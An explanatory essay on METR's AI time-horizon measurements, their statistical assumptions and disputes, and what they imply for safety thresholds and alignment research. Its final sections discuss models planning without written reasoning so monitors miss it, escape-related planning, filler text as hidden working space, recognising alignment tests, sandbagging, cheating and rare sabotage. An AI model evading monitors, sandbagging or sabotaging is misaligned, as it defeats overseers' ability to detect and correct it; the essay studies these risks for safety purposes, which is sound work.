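On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results for a new set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, so the scale now depends more on METR's judgment and less on measured times. METR also added some open-ended tasks that need judgment, on which models still do worse than people.

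The new figures fit the old ones fairly well. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a leading model released seven months later should have a horizon of about 46 hours. Astra came out in September with a horizon of about 40 hours. The agreement is only rough evidence, because Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours and the two models' horizons were measured on different tasks.

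In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, progress had been fast enough that she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. At about 110 days, it lies between the two most recent doubling times from version 1.1 (131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024), so it doesn't show that growth is still accelerating.

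The 2025 paper also extrapolated to a horizon of one month, or 167 hours, because new employees often start being useful after about that long. Its central estimate for the first such model was mid-2029, although the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave 2027. Going from Astra's 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings, so at 3.6 months each, a model would get there around April 2027, some seven months after Astra's release. If METR's estimated task lengths were all twice too long, Astra's true horizon would be 20 hours and the date would be one doubling later, in the summer of 2027. A return to the original pace would instead delay it to about November 2027.

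## Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

Forecasts such as the estimate that AI will reach a one-month horizon in April 2027 depend on METR's assumption that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. They also depend on whose time is measured, because a newcomer to a project and the person who wrote the code can take very different amounts of time to make the same fix.

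### Difficulty estimated from results

Item response theory, the exam statistics that METR's method resembles, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same set of results. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability a, each question has a difficulty d, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A student with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, a 50% chance at difficulty 2 and 27% at difficulty 3. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that make the actual right and wrong answers most probable, so a question that only the best students solve gets a high difficulty.

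Abilities estimated this way have no natural unit. METR measures difficulty in human time, so it can express ability in minutes or hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that this also lets METR calculate each model's horizon separately, whereas in ordinary item response theory a model's score can change when other models' results are added.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

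In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption of equal steps on METR's data. They used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

Human time predicts difficulty for AI well over the whole range, from seconds to 30 hours. On METR's logarithmic scale, difficulty rises in a nearly straight line over most of that range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

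To check that the new curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones.

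METR's recordings of its baseliners suggest one cause of the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task labeled 10 minutes might then contain 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of real work, and a model reads instructions almost instantly.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons almost exactly match their own estimates of Rasch ability, after rescaling them to fit the same graph. The published horizons match these estimates more closely than they match Nguyen and Fithian's corrected time horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the curve could turn flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where METR's older set of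 tasks ends.

They suggest five questions for anyone who uses a label such as human time to measure ability:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that people want to know about?
- Do a single difficulty for each task and a single ability for each system describe the results well?
- Does the label have an objective meaning that stays the same across tasks, and do testers measure it accurately?
- Does the label predict how hard the tasks are for AI?
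- Does an equal step in the label mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Their study assumes that the answers to the first three questions are yes and tests the last two. On METR's tasks, human time predicts difficulty for AI overall, but equal steps in human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

### Human time in other kinds of work

Human time best predicts difficulty for AI when a task is long because it has many steps that depend on each other, since errors then compound. If a task is long for another reason, such as the amount of typing, its length may hardly matter to a machine.

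METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, math contests and competitive programming, the best models of the time had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, about the same as on METR's own tasks. Their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks had contributed to 75% of the failures its designers examined, so a small weakness in one skill may explain much of the gap. Most of these horizons were doubling every two to six months, but Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double the distance or time it could drive without a failure.

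Questions about videos didn't fit the pattern. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of its ability. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, METR then counted only the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the needed footage lowered a small OpenAI model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could have been due to chance.

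Video length is a poor substitute for human time, since a person can skip through an hour-long film to find one scene. The result is therefore more a reason to avoid convenient substitutes than evidence against human time itself. The price of a freelance programming job is another poor substitute. On the SWE-Lancer benchmark, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, although expensive jobs presumably take programmers longer.

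METR regards a time horizon as meaningless if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. On METR's own tasks, the multiplier is about 1.8.

A large study of office work falls well short of this minimum. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models. The work covered over 6,000 kinds of task from a US government list of occupations, all at least partly text-based. People with experience of the job reported how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers passed. From that starting point, the success rate was only 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long.

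| | Effect of doubling the length on the odds of failure | Success on a task ten times as long, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | × 1.8 | 17% |
| Text-based work tasks | × 1.08 | 53% |

Mertens and colleagues found no statistically detectable effect of task length in about half of the job families. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

When the curve is this flat, a small change in the standard for success moves the time horizon a lot. On the fitted curves, models succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 100 hours if the work only has to be minimally sufficient, but about 2.6 hours if it has to match an average worker's. The overall success rate falls only from 60% to 50% under the stricter standard.

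The same problem affects growth rates. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of tasks leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figures. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, this corresponds to tasks about 45 times as long, but success on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from 60% to 70%. If success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's curve, the same 10-point gain would correspond to tasks only 1.7 times as long. The two doubling times therefore aren't directly comparable as measures of progress.

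Errors in the reported times may explain part of the flatness. Workers reported task lengths from experience, and if they overstated some short tasks and understated some long ones, length will seem to matter less than it does. But noise alone could explain the gap between the two slopes only if it made up roughly 85% of the variation in the reported lengths (on the logarithmic scale), which seems too much. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. A long report takes a person hours to write, but one weak paragraph rarely ruins it, whereas one wrong line can stop a program from running.

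METR's human task times are noisy too. In a research note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) tentatively estimated that correcting for the noise would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Features other than length also make software tasks harder for AI. METR checked its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a resource that can run out. Among tasks of similar length, each additional kind lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. METR's tasks had an average of 3.2 kinds of messiness, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. A research paper that takes someone 40 hours is therefore probably much harder for a model than a typical 40-hour task on METR's scale.

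### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. METR compared outside contractors with maintainers, the employees who look after a piece of software, on real repairs to METR's own code. Maintainers reviewed the results as they would a colleague's work, giving a score of 1 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws, and 0.25 if it needed changes first.

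| Repair | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 0.75 |

METR summarizes these results as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. The range comes from only four repairs, and the contractor with the smallest slowdown hadn't produced acceptable work after 113 minutes, so the true lower end may be above 5.

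AI models succeeded on these repairs about as often as METR would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than it would expect from the maintainers' times. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. On METR's scale, the best of them should have been able to complete a five-minute task but not a 93-minute one.

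However, contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools (one asked what a particular program was), while the models knew them but lost track of how the parts of the project fitted together. The models' results may match the contractors' times partly by coincidence, and a model that learned to find its way around a project would no longer have this limitation.

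An employer considering giving a maintainer's work to an AI should count the maintainer's hours. If the contractors' slowdown relative to maintainers applied to all tasks, a 40-hour horizon in contractors' time would be about 2 to 8 hours in maintainers' time. That correction would be too large for most of METR's tasks, because METR designed them to need little project-specific knowledge. Its contractors are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the time labels shorter.

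### Converting errors in time into errors in dates

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too. The trend line moves up or down, but the doubling time stays the same. The forecast date for any given horizon then moves by

shift = doubling time × log₂(factor)

On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that estimated how large such an error could be. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This table converts that factor, and the two ends of the contractors' slowdown, into dates:

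| Factor | Shift if horizons double every 3.6 months | Shift if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 18 | 15 months | 29 months |

Using typical maintainers' hours would move the estimated date of a one-month horizon from April 2027 to about the end of 2027 if the factor were 5, and to the summer of 2028 if it were 18. So if the trend continues, an error that greatly changes the estimate of what a model can do today has only a modest effect on the forecast.

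Errors of this kind matter more as the target gets closer. In 2025, METR calculated that o1, with a 39-minute horizon, was eight doublings away from a one-month horizon. If its true horizon had been half as long, it would have been nine doublings away. GPT-6 Astra is only two doublings away, so the same error would make the wait 50% longer.

The doubling time was much more stable in the reanalysis. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, or at most about 11 days on a doubling time of 3.6 months. But one possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, who work faster, those tasks' labels would be too short relative to those of easier tasks. The best models' horizons would then also be too short, and true growth would be faster than the graph shows.

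### The baseliners' own horizon

METR calculated a time horizon for people using the same method it uses for models. It paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was only about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 had passed that in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

METR considers the human figure artificially low. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay also rewarded giving up early, because METR mainly wanted to time successful attempts. Someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing quickly and starting another.

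METR times only successful attempts, which probably lowers the figure further. A task that would take most people six hours could be labeled a three-hour task, and the failed attempts would then count as failures at a three-hour task.

Witkin criticizes the pay as part of a broader attack on METR's measurements in *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer. Witkin argues that hourly wages gave the baseliners a reason to work slowly, which would make the human times too long. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success equal to half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. The fastest person received a further bonus calculated at the full rate, but Witkin thinks this was too uncertain to make most people hurry.

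The arithmetic doesn't clearly support his claim that the pay encouraged people to work slowly. Suppose three people each earn $80 an hour, spend an average of three hours on a task, and compete for a $240 bonus that goes to the fastest. Someone with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect $80 from the bonus. Working an hour longer would also earn $80, but could lose them the bonus. If METR had other tasks for them, they could earn that hour's pay on the next one anyway. The incentive to give up early, which METR itself describes, is clearer than an incentive to work slowly.

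The low human success rates have also led to a proposal to measure the task length up to which a model succeeds more often than people do, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. This would be fairer in one respect, because people don't reliably complete long tasks either. If people succeed half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, and each doubling of length lowers the logarithm of their odds of success by 0.3, their success rate on a task of one working month would be only about 12%. Requiring 50% from a model would therefore demand far more than people achieve.

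The comparison is extremely sensitive to the human results, however. In this invented example, a model has a 50% horizon of three hours:

| Fall in the model's log odds per doubling | Model leads up to, if people's horizon is 1.5 hours | Model leads up to, if people's horizon is 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.5 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.35 | 192 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.30 | Any length | No lead at any length |

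A slightly flatter curve moves the point where people overtake the model from about a day's work to more than a month's. Better-motivated people would move it to three hours. With baselines as uncertain as METR's, the measure could therefore show that a model is superhuman on tasks of every length or that it falls behind people on tasks longer than about three hours. It would be much more useful with baseliners who had the right expertise and a good reason to finish.

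### The dispute over METR's graph

Witkin concludes that "the METR graph cannot be saved" and that researchers should look for better evidence elsewhere. Most tasks have only about three successful human attempts, and METR found the people who made them mainly through its employees' professional networks. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest collection, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. He cites the contractors' slowdown as further proof that METR's human times are too long.

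Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 paper, accepts many of the same limits. In a January 2026 note for METR, he wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He added that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners, and that taking ordinary averages of the baseliners' times instead of geometric means would lengthen the tasks by about 25%. But he stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which he considers more important than the horizon of any one model.

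They therefore disagree mainly about whether the errors are similar at every task length. Witkin argues that they aren't, because a specialist may save little time on a one-minute task but finish a long one much sooner than a generalist would. If so, correcting the time labels would reduce them most for long tasks, and the horizon would have grown more slowly than METR's graph shows.

METR's own paper contains an example of time estimates that were further off for short tasks than for long ones. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. The people METR timed took about eight times as long as estimated on four of the shortest repairs, but only about 10% longer on two repairs in the one-to-four-hour range. With the annotators' estimates, models' time horizons doubled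 every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period. METR thinks the uneven estimates may explain part of the difference.

Kwa argues that METR's tasks cover too wide a range of lengths for such errors to matter much in the long run. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, or about 13 doublings. If the labels were right at the short end and twice as long as they should be at the long end, the true range would be 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 8% longer.

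That reply is weaker for recent growth, which covers fewer doublings. Going from a horizon of 1 hour to 40 hours at 3.6 months per doubling takes about 19 months. If the 40-hour tasks really take 20 hours, the true doubling time over that period is 4.4 months. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham similarly warned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have only estimated times. The same caution applies to the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

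Witkin also correctly objects that METR's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in its human times, and he expects that uncertainty to be enormous. But when ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. This calculation answers the complaint about too few attempts better than the complaint about who made them, because it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

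Even with an accurate doubling time, forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the growth curve. Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026). They described past progress about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing one assumption about how growth accelerates can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. That shift is far larger than any of the errors in human time would cause.

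One reader of Transformer replied that critics of the graph should predict how much its results would change under better conditions. Witkin's claim about specialists could be tested by paying them to repeat a sample of METR's tasks. If they took as long as the original baseliners on 10-minute tasks but only a fifth as long on 16-hour ones, the doubling time over that range would rise from 7 months to about 11. The horizon would still more than double every year.

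## What these benchmarks show about abilities that matter for alignment

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Some policies define a threshold for automated AI research by comparing the model with a certain kind of employee. These thresholds matter for alignment because a model that can do AI research could speed up the arrival of systems that nobody knows how to control. It would also be working on the code and computers that train its successors.

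### Thresholds that name an employee

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

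Both thresholds name a reference population, but Anthropic's is about replacing a person and OpenAI's is about helping one. A model that needs constant supervision could meet OpenAI's threshold if it saved researchers enough work. Anthropic's threshold also depends on how long the researcher has worked at the company, because an entry-level researcher knows much more about its code after a year than in the first week.

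Full automation is hard to reach for a model that is much better at some tasks than others. Suppose a model can do 90% of an entry-level researcher's work almost instantly, and a person has to do the rest. The model hasn't fully automated the job, but one person can now do up to ten times as much. A company that watched only for full automation would get no warning of that speedup.

METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR wrote that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's evidence included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR thought the survey showed little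 because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's early-2025 experiment, for example, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR also objected that Anthropic counted one missing response as a "no" when presenting the results.

A model could also meet Anthropic's old threshold without changing the pace of research much. If a shortage of computing power for experiments limits a company's research, replacing its junior researchers would mainly save wages.

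### Doubled progress

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a threshold that doesn't mention a person. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The 2025 policy already had a similar idea in one of its higher thresholds, which was about fitting two years of average progress into one.

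METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI research and development at the company was speeding up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

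This threshold avoids the question of which people to compare a model with, but it needs a reference period. If AI was already making research 10% faster during METR's baseline period, a measured doubling means research is 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI.

It also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, as METR's time horizon does. METR's public estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

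The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This also fits the data quite well, and it would mean that the pace of progress has increased but not doubled. A jump alone would not explain the data, because the unreleased models that METR saw kept improving quickly after it.

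METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest accounting, if the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the original pace. Whether that satisfies the policy depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly". Readers can't check the attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

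Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious, finding it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold but agreeing that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

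### How much faster the researchers work

Doubled progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work, as Cotra explains. AI capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal importance,

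pace of improvement in methods ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra then allows for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

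By the same formula, an assistant as productive as the researcher would double the labor but make methods improve only about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. At least in this model, OpenAI's threshold of a mid-career engineer is therefore much lower than the threshold of doubled progress.

Other evidence gives lower figures but covers less of the work. In July, Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's research notes, Thomas Kwa argued that this implied coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as fast. METR's pilot on a fixed research task found a 1.8x speedup, but this measured only the gain from one model to a newer one.

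In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that the leading models have an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. He also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at any given length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%.

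Models with short horizons on real work could still double progress, because a researcher can hand them hundreds of 12-minute pieces and combine the results. But a model that needs its work divided that finely is a poor replacement for an entry-level researcher. Also, Naam's figures are for OpenAI and Google, while METR's assessment is of Anthropic.

### Tests of research judgment

Much of METR's evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check. This is harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

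In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

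In the evaluation-design task, models must meet a fixed standard set by METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living. A typical software engineer might also fail to produce an evaluation they would use. The result shows that the models fall short of METR's needs, but not that they perform worse than most people, or even most engineers.

The philosophy task does compare models with people, but philosophical arguments have no answer key that everyone accepts. If testers treat expert readers' ratings as correct, a model that judges arguments better than those readers will lose points whenever it disagrees with them. This matters little while models are clearly worse than people, but if they caught up, the test could no longer distinguish better judgment from worse.

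METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings can both be true, since researchers may have no use for a competent design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

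### Automating alignment research

These results bear on the hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Designing evaluations is part of that research, and scoring a philosophical argument resembles deciding whether an argument for a model's safety holds up. Researchers can test whether a new training method makes a model more capable by seeing whether its scores rise, but they have no equally good check for honesty, because a model that has only learned to appear honest may pass the same tests as an honest one.

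If AI speeds up work that is easy to check more than work that isn't, safety research could fall behind capabilities research. Suppose that, measured at the pace before AI assistance, capabilities research makes two years of progress every year and alignment research makes 1.2. After two years, capabilities research would have made four years' worth of progress and alignment research 2.4.

Automatic checks overstate the quality of AI work even in programming, where they are most reliable. METR reports in its research notes that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Alignment research that no test covers would presumably need at least as much human review. If the work turns out to be unusable, the time spent reviewing it is wasted. For example, a person who needs 40 hours to design an evaluation would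 take 5% longer if they first spent two hours reading an AI design and then discarded it.

However, a lot of alignment research is programming and experiments with measurable results, such as training a classifier to catch harmful requests. AI can already speed up that part and leave researchers more time for judgment. But the part AI can't do limits the total speedup. If judgment makes up 40% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the whole project goes at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4).

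### Reasoning that models do not write out

Most leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers read it, often with the help of another AI system, to look for cheating or harmful plans. This method depends on models needing to write, just as a person can add two small numbers mentally but needs paper for a long calculation. If a model can't work out a harmful plan without writing, testers have a chance to find the plan in its chain of thought.

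*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, measures how much models can do without writing anything out. Its metric, a version of METR's time horizon, is how long humans take on problems that a model solves half the time when it has to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Based on data up to April 2026, the study's median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and its estimate for the end of the decade was 30 minutes.

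In September 2026, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought). They told Astra to start its reply with the final answer and then stop, and it used no hidden reasoning. Some of the results were:

| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
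| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. It also made no mistakes on a test that requires up to ten lookups, each of which depends on the one before.

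The researchers found it hard to turn these scores into a time horizon, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the set had few long tasks. They tried several methods:

| Benchmarks used for the estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours | 1 minute |
| The same 31, plus ten imaginary ones that Astra always fails | 19 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
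| Only those on which Astra's results vary enough | 9 minutes | Not given |

The imaginary benchmarks have tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours. One reader objected that assuming Astra would fail them all contradicts the fitted curve, which predicts some successes. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative when a model passes nearly everything, and that a no-CoT horizon of 32 hours seems implausible. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the typical estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. They settled on 8 minutes to 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

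Even the low end of that range is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028. The size of the jump from GPT-5.5 is less certain, because the intervals for the two models overlap and the researchers gave Astra a different prompt. The median across the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable horizon for Astra was 2 to 3 minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon, which would suggest no jump. But that median is probably too low, because it leaves out the benchmarks on which Astra improved so much that it made almost no mistakes. The 80% horizon is the most stable figure, because many tasks are about a minute long.

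### What a monitor could miss

If Astra's 15 to 40 minutes applied to planning, it could do a fair amount of hidden planning. One reader of the results pointed out that a person needs only a few minutes to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate. A model could also repeat such thoughts many times during a long task. Another reader thought competent monitoring could still work, because an hour isn't enough to plan an ambitious project or evade a good monitor. The same reader called the trend extremely concerning.

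It is unclear how well the horizon describes hidden planning. Astra's horizon across individual benchmarks ranged from about 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it was committing sabotage. A plan for evading oversight might resemble either task. The 50% success rate is also a weak standard for hidden planning, because a plan that depends on several hidden steps fails if any of them goes wrong.

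Models may also be able to use meaningless text as working space. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. Scores rose much less on other benchmarks and tended to fall on one test of scheming. The researchers supplied this filler, but if a model could get the same benefit from filler it wrote itself, someone reading it would see only a list of numbers.

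A model might also learn to keep certain thoughts out of its written reasoning. METR's research notes describe an experiment in which four models were trained on a few examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. The average rate at which they followed such instructions on different tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

### Ability and propensity

Comparing a model with human experts measures its ability but not its propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that writes code as well as a senior engineer can probably insert a hidden flaw as well as one, but its score doesn't indicate whether it would.

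Testers study a model's propensity to misbehave by giving it an opportunity and watching what it does. This works poorly if the model recognizes the test, because good behavior may then show only how it behaves when it suspects that someone is watching. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's research notes, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap.

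A related problem with ability tests is that a model can score below its true ability. This may happen because of poor elicitation, as when an unsuitable interface lowered Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Underestimates are more serious when the score is used to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. Someone choosing between two products loses little if one is better than it seemed, but a company that misses a dangerous ability will release the model without the safeguards it promised.

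METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in GPT-5. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely and revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Reviewing written reasoning becomes less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down, and giving a wrong answer on purpose may take very little reasoning.

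The same improvement can help people monitor AI systems. In the tests without written reasoning, one task was to detect sandbagging. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1.5% of innocent cases, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the sandbagging and Astra caught 73%. Astra did worse than GPT-5.5 at spotting attempts to corrupt training data (53% against 66%), but that test had only 36 cases.

### Rare failures and many copies

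A 50% time horizon describes a model's typical performance, but a single unusual attempt could do the most harm. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. If testers run all 228 tasks in METR's version 1.1 six times each, they have about a 13% chance of seeing any sabotage in the 1,368 attempts. A company that runs the model a million times should expect 100 cases. If testers see no sabotage, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.2%, which would still allow more than 2,000 cases in a million runs.

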